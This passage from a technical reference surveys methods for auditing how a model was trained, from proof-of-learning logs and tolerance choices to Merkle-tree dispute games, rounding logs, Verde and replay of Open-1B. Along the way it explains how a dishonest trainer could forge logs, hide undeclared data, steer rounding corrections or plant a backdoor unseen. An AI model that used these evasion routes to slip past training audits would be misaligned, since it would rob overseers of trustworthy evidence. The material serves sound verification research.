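Keeping this log doesn't change the training, and most developers save checkpoints anyway. After training, the prover encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. Nobody else can then copy the log and claim to have had it first. The hashes let a prover keep private data back until a dispute arises. Without them, a dishonest prover could then invent data to fit the log.

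The log is evidence of ownership because a thief usually has only the final weights. Jia and colleagues argue that the thief can't reconstruct the intermediate weights, since every training step adds a little hardware noise. They prove that if this noise is independent from step to step, the run's entropy, a measure of how many paths training could take, grows in proportion to the number of steps. If noise gave each step just two equally likely results, a run of 78,000 steps would have 2⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible paths.

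The assumption of independent noise is doubtful, because the measurements described earlier don't support it and a deterministic machine produces no noise. A thief would still have to guess the starting weights and the order of the data, so the log may still be hard to reconstruct, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

### The starting weights

The verifier first checks the weights the run started from. Without this check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps accurately, and claim that the stolen weights were the run's random initialization.

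Most networks start from weights drawn from a simple, publicly known distribution. The verifier compares each layer of the first checkpoint with this distribution using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far the share of weights below each value departs from the expected share. In a 20-layer image network, training made at least one layer fail this test after an average of 7 steps, when the network's accuracy was 10.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In a 50-layer network, a single step was enough.

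The test can also reject honest provers. Jia and colleagues test each layer at the 1 percent level and reject the log if any layer fails. With 20 independent layers, this would reject properly drawn weights about 18 percent of the time. Testing each layer at a stricter level solves this. Jia and colleagues mention such a correction only for layers whose starting weights depend on one another, but independent layers need it too.

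A fine-tuned model can't pass the test because it starts from an existing model, so its developer must also submit the earlier model's log. That model may have started from another one, and Jia and colleagues call the resulting series of logs a chain of trust. The chances of passing multiply along the chain, so if each honest log passes with probability 0.95, a chain of five passes with probability 0.77. Jia and colleagues concede that this limits the method for very long chains. The chain also can't be verified if the developer of the original model kept no log.

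### Rerunning the largest updates

Next the verifier reruns selected segments. It loads the stored weights W(t), trains for k steps on the recorded batches with the recorded settings, and obtains weights W′(t+k). The segment passes if

‖W′(t+k) − W(t+k)‖ ≤ δ,

where W(t+k) is the next checkpoint in the log and δ is the tolerance. Because every segment starts from a stored checkpoint, rounding differences have only k steps in which to grow.

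To choose the segments, the verifier computes the distance between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and reruns the Q largest updates in every epoch (one pass over the training data). Updates from honest training tend to be small, so a large one is more suspicious. Jia and colleagues tested the rule on a log that joined two unrelated runs. The jump at the join was about as large as the distance between two independently trained models, and checking only the largest update of each epoch was enough to find it. The run had 200 epochs of 390 steps, so a verifier who picked 200 steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of checking the join. Because a fixed rule is predictable, Jia and colleagues suggest also checking some updates at random.

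### Storage, computation and data

The interval k involves a compromise. Frequent checkpoints take up more storage, but each segment is shorter and cheaper to rerun. For the 78,000-step run, with one segment checked per epoch, the formulas of Jia and colleagues give:

| Checkpoint every | Checkpoints stored | Steps rerun | Share of the training data the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 78,000 | 200 | 40% |
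| 10 steps | 7,800 | 2,000 | 99% |
| 390 steps (one epoch) | 200 | 78,000 | 100% |

Jia and colleagues point out that the method needs no extra storage if the developer already saves one checkpoint per epoch. But each epoch then has only one segment, so checking one segment per epoch means repeating the entire training. A verifier without enough computing power for that would have to skip some epochs.

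The last column matters when the training data is private. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the verifier repeats 2.6 percent of the training but sees nearly all the data, because the examples fall into new batches each epoch. Jia and colleagues suggest that cryptographic methods could keep the data confidential but would require more computation.

Storing checkpoints becomes a serious burden for large models. At 16 bits per weight, a checkpoint of Open-1B takes about 3.2 gigabytes, so saving one at every step would require around 260 terabytes. Saving one every 100 steps, as its developers did, requires about 2.6 terabytes. If the optimizer keeps running averages, the verifier needs those too.

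### Measured reproduction errors

Jia and colleagues measured how closely an honest log can be repeated, using the 20-layer network and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Their yardstick was the average distance between two models with the same design and data but different starting weights and batches, which was 71.4. The table gives the largest error as a share of this distance:

| What they repeated | Error relative to independent runs |
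|---|---|
| Single steps | 0.1% |
| The whole run | 95.5% |
| The whole run with PyTorch's deterministic operations | 56.9% |

Repeating the whole run from the same starting weights, with the same batches in the same order, produced a model almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. A verifier who compared only the final weights would therefore have to reject an honest prover.

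The deterministic operations helped less than one might expect and brought no improvement on the 50-layer network. Jia and colleagues suspect that PyTorch's setting missed the main source of variation there. The operations also lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues later got an error of exactly zero in TensorFlow when they repeated single steps on the same GPU with deterministic operations turned on (*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, 2024).

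### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance has to lie above the error of honest repetition and far below the distance between independent runs:

largest honest error < δ ≪ distance between independent runs.

Honest logs fail if δ is too small, but if δ approaches the distance between independent runs, the verifier can no longer tell a repetition from an unrelated model. The blog post *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021) recommends a δ two orders of magnitude below the distance between independent models. For the 20-layer network, that δ is about 0.7, ten times the error of a single repeated step (roughly 0.07).

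The more segments a verifier checks, the larger δ must be to keep the same share of honest logs from failing. Suppose an honest segment passes with probability 0.999. If the verifier checks 200 segments and the errors are independent, an honest log passes with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 percent, so nearly one in five fails. For only one in a hundred to fail, each segment would have to pass with probability of about 0.99995. The verifier can reach that rate by raising δ to allow for rarer errors, but this also makes it easier for a false segment to pass.

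The honest error depends on hardware that the verifier may not have. Suliman and colleagues repeated single steps in the training of a small digit-recognition network on two types of GPU, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100, and found errors of these sizes:

| Training | Repeated on the same type of GPU | Repeated on the other type |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Deterministic | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |

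A verifier who calibrates on an RTX 4090 might set δ to 10⁻⁸ and then reject a genuine log from a V100, whose error is 10 or even 100 times larger. If the verifier raises δ to 10⁻⁶, it accepts the genuine log, but also any false step whose result is within 10⁻⁶ of its own. A verifier without access to the original type of GPU can't measure the right δ directly.

The number format matters more than the GPU does. Across four networks, Suliman and colleagues found errors of at most about 10⁻⁶ with float32, but up to 6 × 10⁻⁴ when training used bfloat16 for part of the arithmetic. Network size and batch size had little effect. Logs of large models trained in bfloat16 would therefore need a looser tolerance.

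Even for float32, the largest error Suliman and colleagues measured is tens of thousands of times smaller than the 0.07 of Jia and colleagues. The two groups used different networks and software, so the cause of the difference isn't clear. A tolerance copied from one study to the other's set-up would be either too loose to be useful or far too strict.

Jia and colleagues support the scheme's security with experiments and a conjecture that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) report in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that researchers in several later works got the original scheme to accept logs of training that did not happen.

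### What an accepted log establishes

If no such attack produced the log and every segment passes, the verifier knows that a valid path to these weights exists. Each checkpoint follows from the one before, with the recorded data and settings, up to an error of δ. This does not show that the trainer took that path. Thudi and colleagues similarly describe an accepted step as plausible, and say that other checkpoints could have passed in its place.

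A plausible log may be enough to settle an ownership dispute, because the suspect is a thief who never had a log. When an auditor asks which data a developer used, the suspect is the developer, who holds the complete log of the real run. The developer doesn't have to invent a whole history and may need to alter only the steps that used a disputed record. Thudi and colleagues stress that Jia and colleagues did not design their method for this kind of audit.

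A path that matched exactly would be enough for a guarantee that covers every run, as explained earlier, but not for a claim about the path actually taken, such as a privacy guarantee. A log also doesn't rule out selection, because a developer who trained 20 models has 20 genuine logs and can show the most convenient one.

The tolerance weakens the log's support even for an every-run guarantee. With a checkpoint every ten steps and δ = 0.7, the run above has 7,800 segments. If each segment had the largest permitted error, all in the same direction, the errors would add up to 5,460, or 76 times the distance between two unrelated models. So a verifier can't conclude from the log that the final weights are close to what the stated procedure would have computed in exact arithmetic, or on any particular machine.

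A theorem can still apply if it allows for an error at the end of each segment, like the term q(t) in the earlier formula for training with rounding. But this error can be as large as δ, and the theorem must hold even if a dishonest trainer chose it, so a theorem that allows for rounding may not be enough. The next section covers audits that remove the tolerance.

### Whether weights determine their history

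In the one-weight network from the start of this reference, an input of 2 with the correct answer 3 moved the weight from 1 to 1.4. An input of 1 with the same answer has the gradient 2 · (1 − 3) = −4, the same as the original example, so it also moves the weight to 1.4. Someone who sees only the two weights can't tell which example the trainer used. At 1.4, the gradients are no longer equal. The original example's is −0.8 and the other's is −3.2.

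Thudi and colleagues prove that near-coincidences also exist for large networks. Average gradients over large batches from the same source are all close to the overall mean. If b is the batch size and σ² the total variance of the update from a single example, then

P(the batch's update is at least ε from the mean) ≤ σ² / (b · ε²).

With σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, a batch of a million examples is within 0.01 of the mean with at least 99 percent probability. Two independent batches of this size are within 0.02 of each other with at least 98 percent probability, even if they share no examples. Thudi and colleagues use this to derive a theorem for a trainer who may choose the batch size and draw as much fresh data as needed. For every tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger dataset, and a completely different dataset could replace that larger one in the log. They conclude that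 neither the final weights nor the sequence of checkpoints is enough to determine which data the trainer used.

The theorem may require very large batches. For an ordinary batch of 128 examples, the bound in the example above is 78, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. In experiments on digit recognition, Thudi and colleagues found substitute batches with errors below 10⁻⁴, and about 10⁻⁶ for large batches. They took this as a sign that the problem is practical.

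*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues, is one of two replies that dispute that. They require exact agreement. They give conditions that a computer can check efficiently on actual checkpoints, and prove that if these conditions hold, no other data could have produced the checkpoint at that step. All the checkpoints they sampled met the conditions. In a talk with the same title, Baluta presented the test as a way for courts to settle disputes over copyrighted training data.

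Unlike in the one-weight example, another batch must reproduce the change in every weight at once, which may mean satisfying millions of equations. The batch must also consist of real examples.

Suliman and colleagues accept that training can be reproduced exactly with the original seeds, software and hardware, but consider it unrealistic to require this everywhere. They also regard the proof by Baluta and colleagues as limited to the substitution methods known at the time. They tested whether the mismatch from substitute data could be small enough to pass as ordinary reproduction error. When every example in a batch had to be replaced, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times the largest honest reproduction error in float32 and float16, and about 100 times in bfloat16. A verifier who has measured the honest error would easily detect a mismatch this large.

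The results were less clear when only one example in a batch changed. Depending on the example and the stage of training, the mismatch ranged from the size of the honest error to nearly 100,000 times that. It was smallest for examples that already had a low loss, because these contribute little to the gradient. A log is therefore weakest as evidence about a record the model had already learned well. However, a record normally appears once in every epoch, so a change to it would have to go unnoticed every time, including early in training, when the loss is still high.

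Suliman and colleagues also studied whether different batches can produce exactly the same gradient in fully connected networks, where every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer. Finding another such batch amounts to solving a system of linear equations. There may be infinitely many solutions in real numbers, but nearly all of them would be unusable as images, whose pixels must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. They conjecture that finding a valid solution may be computationally infeasible, even for very simple models.

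*The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, for linear regression and one-layer networks, the volume of substitute data that passes is roughly proportional to the tolerance ε, and it extends the analysis to smooth losses and batches. Halving the tolerance therefore roughly halves that volume, but any tolerance above zero lets some substitute data pass. A small volume doesn't necessarily mean that such data is hard to find.

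These results are more consistent with each other than the papers' conclusions suggest. With a generous tolerance, many datasets can reproduce the same checkpoints. With a tolerance close to the error of an honest rerun, known substitute datasets mostly fail, and at zero tolerance it is sometimes possible to prove that no substitute exists. But the evidence concerns single steps between given checkpoints, and most of the experiments used small networks. Someone who has only the final weights can conclude much less about how they were trained.

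### Proof-of-training-data

Choi and colleagues address the auditor's question directly. They define a proof-of-training-data as a protocol by which a developer convinces a verifier that a particular dataset produced a model. The developer submits a transcript consisting of the data in order, the settings and the checkpoints. The protocol must satisfy two conditions:

- It accepts an honest transcript with high probability.
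- It rejects, with high probability, every transcript with a false dataset that anyone could feasibly compute.

The second condition is stricter than proof-of-learning's goal, which is only to stop cheats who spend less computing power than the original training required. Choi and colleagues don't claim to prove that their protocol meets this condition, but they test the protocol against a range of attacks, including all those published by then.

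First, the protocol makes the order of the training examples depend on their contents. The developer hashes every example, combines the hashes with a freely chosen 32-bit number, and hashes the result to obtain the seed. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of an example would completely change the order, and the existing checkpoints would no longer fit it. The verifier can also recompute the starting weights instead of testing whether they look random. The argument relies on the hash function behaving like a perfectly random function, which no real hash function does.

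To check that the checkpoints fit the claimed order, Choi and colleagues use a side effect of training: a model temporarily does better on text it has just seen. They measure the memorization of an example d by a model with weights W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out data − loss on d,

where the held-out data comes from the same dataset but plays no part in training. If the average loss on held-out text is 3.3 and the loss on a passage is 3.1, the memorization is 0.2. For a passage that the model hasn't yet encountered, it should be about zero on average.

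They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. For each of the 18 segments, average memorization was highest at the checkpoint right after that segment and then declined. The pattern disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a different data order. The same pattern appeared in three Pythia models and was clearer in the one with a billion weights than in the one with 70 million.

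The same measure helps to detect skipped data. Suppose the verifier picks a threshold such that memorization rises by less than this amount over a segment for 10 percent of held-out passages. If the developer trained on the whole segment, perhaps 1 percent of its passages fall below the threshold. If the developer skipped half of them, the skipped passages behave like held-out ones, and 5.5 percent of all the segment's passages fall below it. Dividing 5.5 by 10 gives 0.55, so the developer skipped at most 55 percent. In simulations with GPT-2, this upper limit was close to the true share and revealed even small omissions. A high value doesn't prove that data is missing, but the verifier can use it to choose which segments to rerun.

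These tests only calculate losses, which takes less compute than training, and a sample of 1 percent of the data is enough. Choi and colleagues put the compute required at 1.3 percent of the original training run's, not counting any segments the verifier reruns, so the verifier can apply the tests to every segment. For reruns, the protocol measures the error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. If they moved by 2 and the rerun ends 0.1 away from the logged weights, the error is 5 percent. This scale is more informative than the distance between independent runs because it accounts for how much training the prover claims to have done in the segment.

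Undeclared data is harder to detect, since the verifier can't measure memorization of text it doesn't know about. Choi and colleagues secretly added 50 percent more text to a segment in one test, and 5 percent more data, in the form of programming code, in another. Memorization of the declared data looked normal both times, but the weights moved noticeably further than in other segments. Smaller additions in a few segments would escape this check on weight movement. They acknowledge that the protocol can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors, which may involve very little data. The protocol can therefore support claims about the bulk of the training data, but it can't show that a particular document was absent.

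The protocol also requires the developer to trust the verifier with the data, weights and code. The experiments cover only language models, and the memorization signal seems to get weaker near the end of training, when the steps become smaller. Because the developer chooses the 32-bit number, there are about four billion permitted seeds for each dataset, so a developer can still train several models and submit the transcript of the one it prefers. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can't hash data that the model hasn't generated yet.

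## Audits that demand exact agreement

Any tolerance for numerical differences lets a dishonest trainer hide small changes. If honest parties can compute identical bits, an audit can demand exact agreement instead. The parties can compare short hashes rather than large files of weights, and trace any disagreement to a single training step or even a single multiplication.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree condenses a long list into one hash. Suppose a run has four checkpoints. The trainer hashes each of them to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄, called the leaves, and then hashes the results in pairs:

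h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Changing one bit of any checkpoint changes its leaf, the hash above it and the root. A trainer who has published the root therefore can't replace a checkpoint later without anyone noticing.

The trainer can also use the tree to give a short proof that an item belongs to the list. For the third checkpoint, the trainer supplies h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier hashes the checkpoint, combines the result with h₄ and then with h₁₂, and compares the outcome with the root. For a list of 1,024 items, the proof is ten hashes, or 320 bytes.

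The same method works for data. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training done by an outside provider, the parties fix the Merkle roots of the initial model and the dataset before training starts. They also record whatever else a replay needs, including the random seeds, data order, step-size schedule and number formats.

### The dispute game

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) adapts a game that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for blockchains. A client pays a trainer for a model, becomes suspicious and asks an auditor to repeat the training. The trainer gives the auditor the settings and the source of randomness. Each builds a Merkle tree from the hashes of their checkpoints, and they compare roots. If the roots match, the audit ends. Otherwise, the trainer and auditor search for the first step where their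 runs disagree, and a judge with little computing power reruns only that step.

Suppose a run has 1,024 steps, both parties hashed their state after every step, and they first disagree at step 700. At each level of the tree they compare the hash that covers the earlier half of the remaining steps:

| Comparison | Steps covered by the hash | Hashes | Steps that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–512 | Same | 513–1,024 |
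| 2 | 513–768 | Different | 513–768 |
| 3 | 513–640 | Same | 641–768 |
| 4 | 641–704 | Different | 641–704 |
| 5 | 641–672 | Same | 673–704 |
| 6 | 673–688 | Same | 689–704 |
| 7 | 689–696 | Same | 697–704 |
| 8 | 697–700 | Different | 697–700 |
| 9 | 697–698 | Same | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Same | 700 |

The judge obtains the weights and optimizer state after step 699, checks them against the hash that both parties accept, and reruns step 700, which is less than a thousandth of the training. Doubling the length of the run adds one comparison, so a run of a million steps needs 20.

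All 2,047 hashes in this tree take up about 65 kilobytes, but the judge also needs the full state after step 699. If the parties save and hash their state less often, the search ends at a longer segment, and the judge has to rerun all of it.

A trainer who doesn't reveal a requested hash by the deadline fails the audit. The game also protects honest trainers, because an auditor who claims that the training was wrong has to point to a particular step, and the judge's rerun may show that the auditor made the mistake.

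With ordinary software on different types of GPU, two honest runs would probably disagree at the first step. The search would end there, and the judge's GPU might match neither party's. An honest trainer with a defective chip can also lose a dispute, since the rerun shows that a step is wrong but not why.

### Recording the direction of rounding

Libraries such as RepOps produce the same bits on different chips by fixing the order of every addition. Srivastava and colleagues instead let each GPU add in its own order and remove the differences by rounding. The trainer computes in 64-bit precision and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits, in both the forward and backward passes. The differences between GPUs are mostly in the last digits of the 64-bit result, which the rounding discards.

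Rounding fails to make two results agree when a value lies close to the boundary between rounding up and down. Suppose the computers keep six significant digits and then round to three. The trainer's GPU gets 1.23499 and the auditor's gets 1.23501, so the trainer rounds to 1.23 and the auditor to 1.24. The trainer therefore logs the direction of rounding. The auditor reads "down" and also rounds to 1.23.

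Copying every direction would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 1.23001 and the auditor 1.22999, both would normally arrive at 1.23, the trainer by rounding down and the auditor by rounding up. An auditor who copied "down" would get 1.22. The trainer therefore records a direction only if the value is further than a threshold τ from the number it rounds to, and otherwise writes "ignore". If two GPUs never differ by more than d, and neighbouring rounded numbers are s apart, any threshold with

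d < τ < s/2 − d

avoids both kinds of error. In the example, s is 0.01 and d is 0.00002, so τ could be 0.001.

Srivastava and colleagues estimated d by running each kind of layer on different GPUs, and found the largest disagreements in convolutions, which involve many multiplications and additions. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) later objected in *Verde* that nothing guarantees the errors will stay within the digits that the rounding removes. If they don't, two honest runs will disagree, so the likely result is a false alarm rather than an undetected fraud.

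Random numbers needed separate treatment. Srivastava and colleagues found that, with the same seed, PyTorch's generator produced identical arrays of up to 40,960 numbers on the five types of GPU they compared. At 40,961 numbers, the output from one type differed from the rest, so they generated longer arrays in pieces.

They tested the method by training ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes and fine-tuning GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, on Shakespeare for one pass. The weights matched exactly for every pair of the three NVIDIA GPU types tested (A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti). When the auditor rounded without using the log, the runs still diverged.

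| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time for the trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time for the auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Entries in the log | 456 million | 92 million |
| Size of the compressed log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Roundings the auditor had to correct | About 25 | About 21 |

In the researchers' unoptimized implementation, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. They also list the slower arithmetic of higher precision as a limitation, and these ratios may not fully include that slowdown.

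The log is large even though five entries fit into one byte. It takes up 96 MB per step, or about 7.5 terabytes over the 78,125 steps of the ResNet-50 run. Srivastava and colleagues point out that saving GPT-2's state at every step for proof-of-learning would take 140 times as much space as their log. That advantage depends on the network, because ResNet-50's 32-bit weights take up about 92 MB, nearly as much as its log for one step. Proof-of-learning can also work with fewer checkpoints.

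The auditor will use only 25 of the log's 456 million entries, but the trainer can't predict which ones. Coarser rounding might help. When the researchers also cleared the last five bits of each 32-bit number, no corrections were necessary in either test. Accuracy didn't change, though training took longer.

### The trainer's influence through the log

A trainer who knows the auditor's GPU can predict which values will fall near a boundary on both machines and choose the direction for each. With n such values, there are up to 2ⁿ possible models, all of which pass the audit. The 25 values in a single step of ResNet-50 allow about 34 million combinations.

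Srivastava and colleagues argue that this freedom is limited, because the trainer still has to use the declared data and settings and so can't insert an arbitrary backdoor. They also compared the effect of changing the GPU with the effect of changing the data order, averaging over ten pairs of models:

| Average difference between two models | Different data order | Different GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | 133.2 | 1.1 |
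| Distance between outputs | 5.3 | 0.26 |

A client who would accept any random data order should therefore have little reason to object to a model that differs only in rounding. But these results are averages, and a dishonest trainer would look for an extreme case. In Summers and Dinneen's 500-pass experiments, changing a single bit eventually had as much effect as changing the data order, so the gap between the two effects may narrow in longer runs. Srivastava and colleagues leave open what an attacker could achieve.

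Under the published correction rule, the auditor follows the log whenever it differs from the auditor's own rounding, even if the auditor's value is far from a rounding boundary. A trainer could record "down" for 1.2399, and the auditor would replace 1.24 with 1.23. This would let the trainer influence millions of values per step instead of about 25. The auditor should prevent this by rejecting any correction to a value further than d from a boundary.

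With the log, the training procedure permits either direction near a boundary, and the trainer may choose between them. A proof of a high-probability guarantee may therefore not cover the audited model.

### Several providers and one referee

Arun and colleagues describe Verde, a protocol for a client who hires at least two providers to run the same job. If all of them return the same result, the client accepts it. If they disagree, a referee finds out who is wrong. An honest provider always wins the dispute, so the accepted result is correct if at least one provider is honest.

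If every provider is dishonest and their answers differ, the referee rejects all but one provider and accepts a wrong answer. If they all give the same wrong answer, no dispute begins. The client therefore needs providers who are unlikely to collude or share a fault. Arun and colleagues give two providers that rent machines from the same data center as an example of this risk.

To find the disputed step, the referee asks for several hashes at once instead of halving the run repeatedly. In the run of 1,024 steps, each provider might save a checkpoint every 32 steps. After comparing the 32 hashes from each, the referee sees that the providers agree at step 672 but not at step 704. Both then repeat those 32 steps, hash every one and send the new hashes, which reveal step 700. Each provider has repeated about 3 percent of the training. If the providers save N checkpoints at each level of the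 search, the repeated share is at most

1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1).

This is 5.3 percent for N = 20 and 1 percent for N = 100. However, storing the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model at 100 checkpoints takes a few terabytes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar compromise for fine-tuning, in which the developer divides layers and steps into blocks, stores values only at the block edges, and recomputes the rest during an audit.

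Rerunning a whole step may still be too much for the referee, so the search continues inside it. The providers list the step's operations, such as matrix multiplications, in an agreed order. For each operation they hash a record that contains its type, its connections to other operations, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The hash of a checkpoint in Verde is the Merkle root of all these records, which stops a provider from changing its account of the step partway through the dispute. The referee finds the first record that differs and looks at what differs in it:

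- If it is the type of operation or its connections, the referee consults the model that the client specified.
- If it is an input from the start of the step, only the honest provider can prove that the input belongs to the agreed checkpoint. If the input came from an earlier operation, both providers have already agreed on that operation's output, so the referee looks up its hash.
- If it is only the output, the referee obtains the inputs and computes the operation.

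Suppose both providers agree that an operation adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4, rounding to three significant digits, but one reports 1000 and the other 1010. The referee adds the numbers in the prescribed order and sees who is right. Without a prescribed order, both providers could be honest. Verde therefore uses RepOps to fix the order, and the providers don't need a rounding log and can't choose the direction of rounding.

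According to Arun and colleagues, computing one operation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. Gensyn's *Verde* announcement suggests that the referee could be a jury of verifiers or a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The smart contract option needs more work. Arun and colleagues note that Ethereum, a widely used blockchain for such programs, has no built-in support for floating-point numbers.

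The providers do most of the extra work. In tests with 32-bit numbers on one GPU, RepOps made training a Llama model with a billion weights 67 percent slower on an A100 and 374 percent slower on a T4, which has less memory. Two providers using A100s would together do about 3.3 times the computation of a single ordinary run. Hashing the model's weights and optimizer state took 2.5 seconds per checkpoint. The researchers left training across several GPUs to future work.

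### Replaying a cluster's step on one device

Gensyn extended RepOps to a cluster for Open-1B. The developers published a hash for each of the model's 80,957 training steps, covering the data batches, weights, optimizer state and gradients of every GPU in the original cluster. Anyone can replay a step on a supported chip and compare the result with its hash, so the audit doesn't require a second provider to repeat the run.

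In the main phase of training, each step used 4.7 million tokens, which the 48 GPUs processed as 288 small batches, six per GPU. The auditor's device processes the same 288 batches one after another and adds the gradients in the same grouping as the cluster did.

A single device would run short of memory if it kept every machine's gradient until the end. Donaghy and colleagues therefore combine two sums as soon as they cover the same number of machines, much as a carry works in binary counting:

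| Machines finished | Sums in storage |
|---|---|
| 1 | g₁ |
| 2 | g₁ + g₂ |
| 3 | g₁ + g₂ and g₃ |
| 4 | (g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄) |
| 5 | (g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄) and g₅ |
| 6 | (g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄) and g₅ + g₆ |

Adding the last two sums reproduces the cluster's grouping exactly. With eight machines, the method holds at most four gradients at once instead of eight, and the program can move unused ones to disk.

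One replay is slow but feasible. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on eight H100 GPUs, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a step of the main phase and about 2.4 years for the whole run. They therefore propose that many auditors each check a small part of the run.

### How much a sample of steps reveals

Suppose a dishonest developer altered m of the N steps, for example by adding undeclared data, and an auditor checks k steps at random. The chance of finding at least one altered step is approximately

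1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ.

For the 80,957 steps of Open-1B, this gives:

| Steps checked | 1 altered step | 10 altered steps | 100 altered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 12% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 73% | Over 99.99% |

Random checks are good at detecting widespread cheating but poor at detecting a single altered step. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one, auditors would have to check about 76,900 steps, nearly the whole run. A developer could use that one step to replace the weights with those of a different model and train honestly from there. A change that large would probably show up in the published checkpoints, but a small one might not. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few data points are enough to add a backdoor.

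The calculation assumes that the developer can't predict which steps the auditor will choose. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, the trainer must commit to the record of the run before learning which steps will be checked. *SciCheck* (2026), which compares results within a tolerance, picks its sample using a random value, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, that doesn't exist until the trainer has committed to the checkpoints. Auditors of Open-1B meet this condition if they choose their steps at random, since the hashes are already public.

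Checking scattered steps takes more work than the table suggests, because full checkpoints exist only for every hundredth step. An auditor checking step 12,345 must start from the checkpoint at step 12,300 and replay 45 steps, unless someone supplies the missing state. For 1,000 random steps, this means replaying about 35,000 steps, or roughly a year of work for one H100. The auditor can check the extra steps too, by comparing each one with its published hash.

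Replaying ten complete intervals of 100 steps takes only about ten days, but the chance of finding an altered step then depends on how the altered steps are distributed. The chance is about 73 percent if the 100 altered steps are in 100 different intervals, but only 1.2 percent if they are all in the same interval.

Complete coverage requires replaying 810 intervals, each taking one H100 about a day. If volunteers picked intervals at random, they would need around 5,900 replays on average to cover them all, so a public list of unchecked intervals would save a lot of work. Volunteers could also falsely report that an interval passed, which is a reason to have several people check each one. A reported mismatch is easier to trust, because anyone can replay the same step and confirm it.

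Gensyn released Open-1B in September 2026, and no outside group appears to have published an audit of it by early October. Members of the Verde team won the Best Poster Award at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy for a poster on verifying machine learning with reproducible operations, but the award was for the method and isn't an independent check of this training run.

### What exact replay proves

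If auditors confirm the starting weights and every step, they establish that w = A(S, r) holds for the released model and the declared code, data and seed. Each replay shows that one state leads to the next, and the hashes ensure that consecutive replays use the same state. An audit of only some steps supports this conclusion but doesn't prove it, because any unchecked step could have deviated from the declared computation.

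The audit has to repeat the weight updates themselves. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning system that exactly replays the environment's recorded responses and protects the record with a hash chain. The replay and the hash chain show that the environment would respond the same way again and that nobody altered the record, but not that the claimed training procedure produced it.

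Even a complete replay doesn't show that the data are benign. Open-1B's training mix contains 332 million documents, mostly web pages. If an attacker had planted harmful text on some of those pages before the developers collected them, every replay would process the same text, compute the same gradients and match the published hashes. Donaghy and colleagues say their audit makes it possible to detect backdoors from undisclosed data. Finding a backdoor in the disclosed data requires inspecting the documents or testing the model.

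An auditor also can't tell from the hashes how many other runs the developer discarded, or whether the code correctly implements the procedure in a theorem. Exact replay of every step shows that these weights came from the declared code, data and seed, which is one of the premises needed to apply a theorem to the model. To conclude that the model rarely gives dangerous answers, the auditor still needs a theorem that covers this procedure, or separate evidence about the weights.

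## Cryptographic proofs of training and attested hardware

An auditor needs the training data and enough computing power to replay training steps. With a cryptographic proof of training, the developer instead does extra computation to produce a proof that anyone can check quickly without seeing the data or the weights. Attested hardware avoids most of that extra computation because a chip signs a statement about what it computed, but users must trust the chip's manufacturer.

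### How a proof of training works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It is succinct if it is short and quick to check compared with the computation it describes. To prove training, the developer first commits to the data and the weights by combining each with a secret random number and publishing a hash of the result. The random number prevents anyone from guessing the data or weights and checking the guess against the hash. The developer then writes every training step as a list of equations between whole numbers, called constraints, and proves that the committed values satisfy all of them.

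In the one-weight network from the start of this reference, an input of 2 with the correct answer 3 moved the weight from 1 to 1.4. If the program stores weights in tenths, the old weight W is 10 and the new weight V is 14. For an input x and a correct answer y, the constraints are

p = x · W, d = p − 10 · y, g = 2 · x · d, 10 · (V − W) + g = 0.

Here p is 20, d is −10 and g is −40, so the last equation holds. The next step would give a weight of 14.8 tenths, which the program has to round to 15. The last constraint therefore needs a remainder r:

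10 · (V − W) + g = r, with −5 ≤ r < 5.

With W = 14 and g = −8, only V = 15 works, and r is 2. If the programmer forgot to limit r, a dishonest developer could choose V = 1,000 and r = 9,852 and still satisfy the equation. A missing constraint like this lets the developer prove false statements even if the cryptography is perfect.

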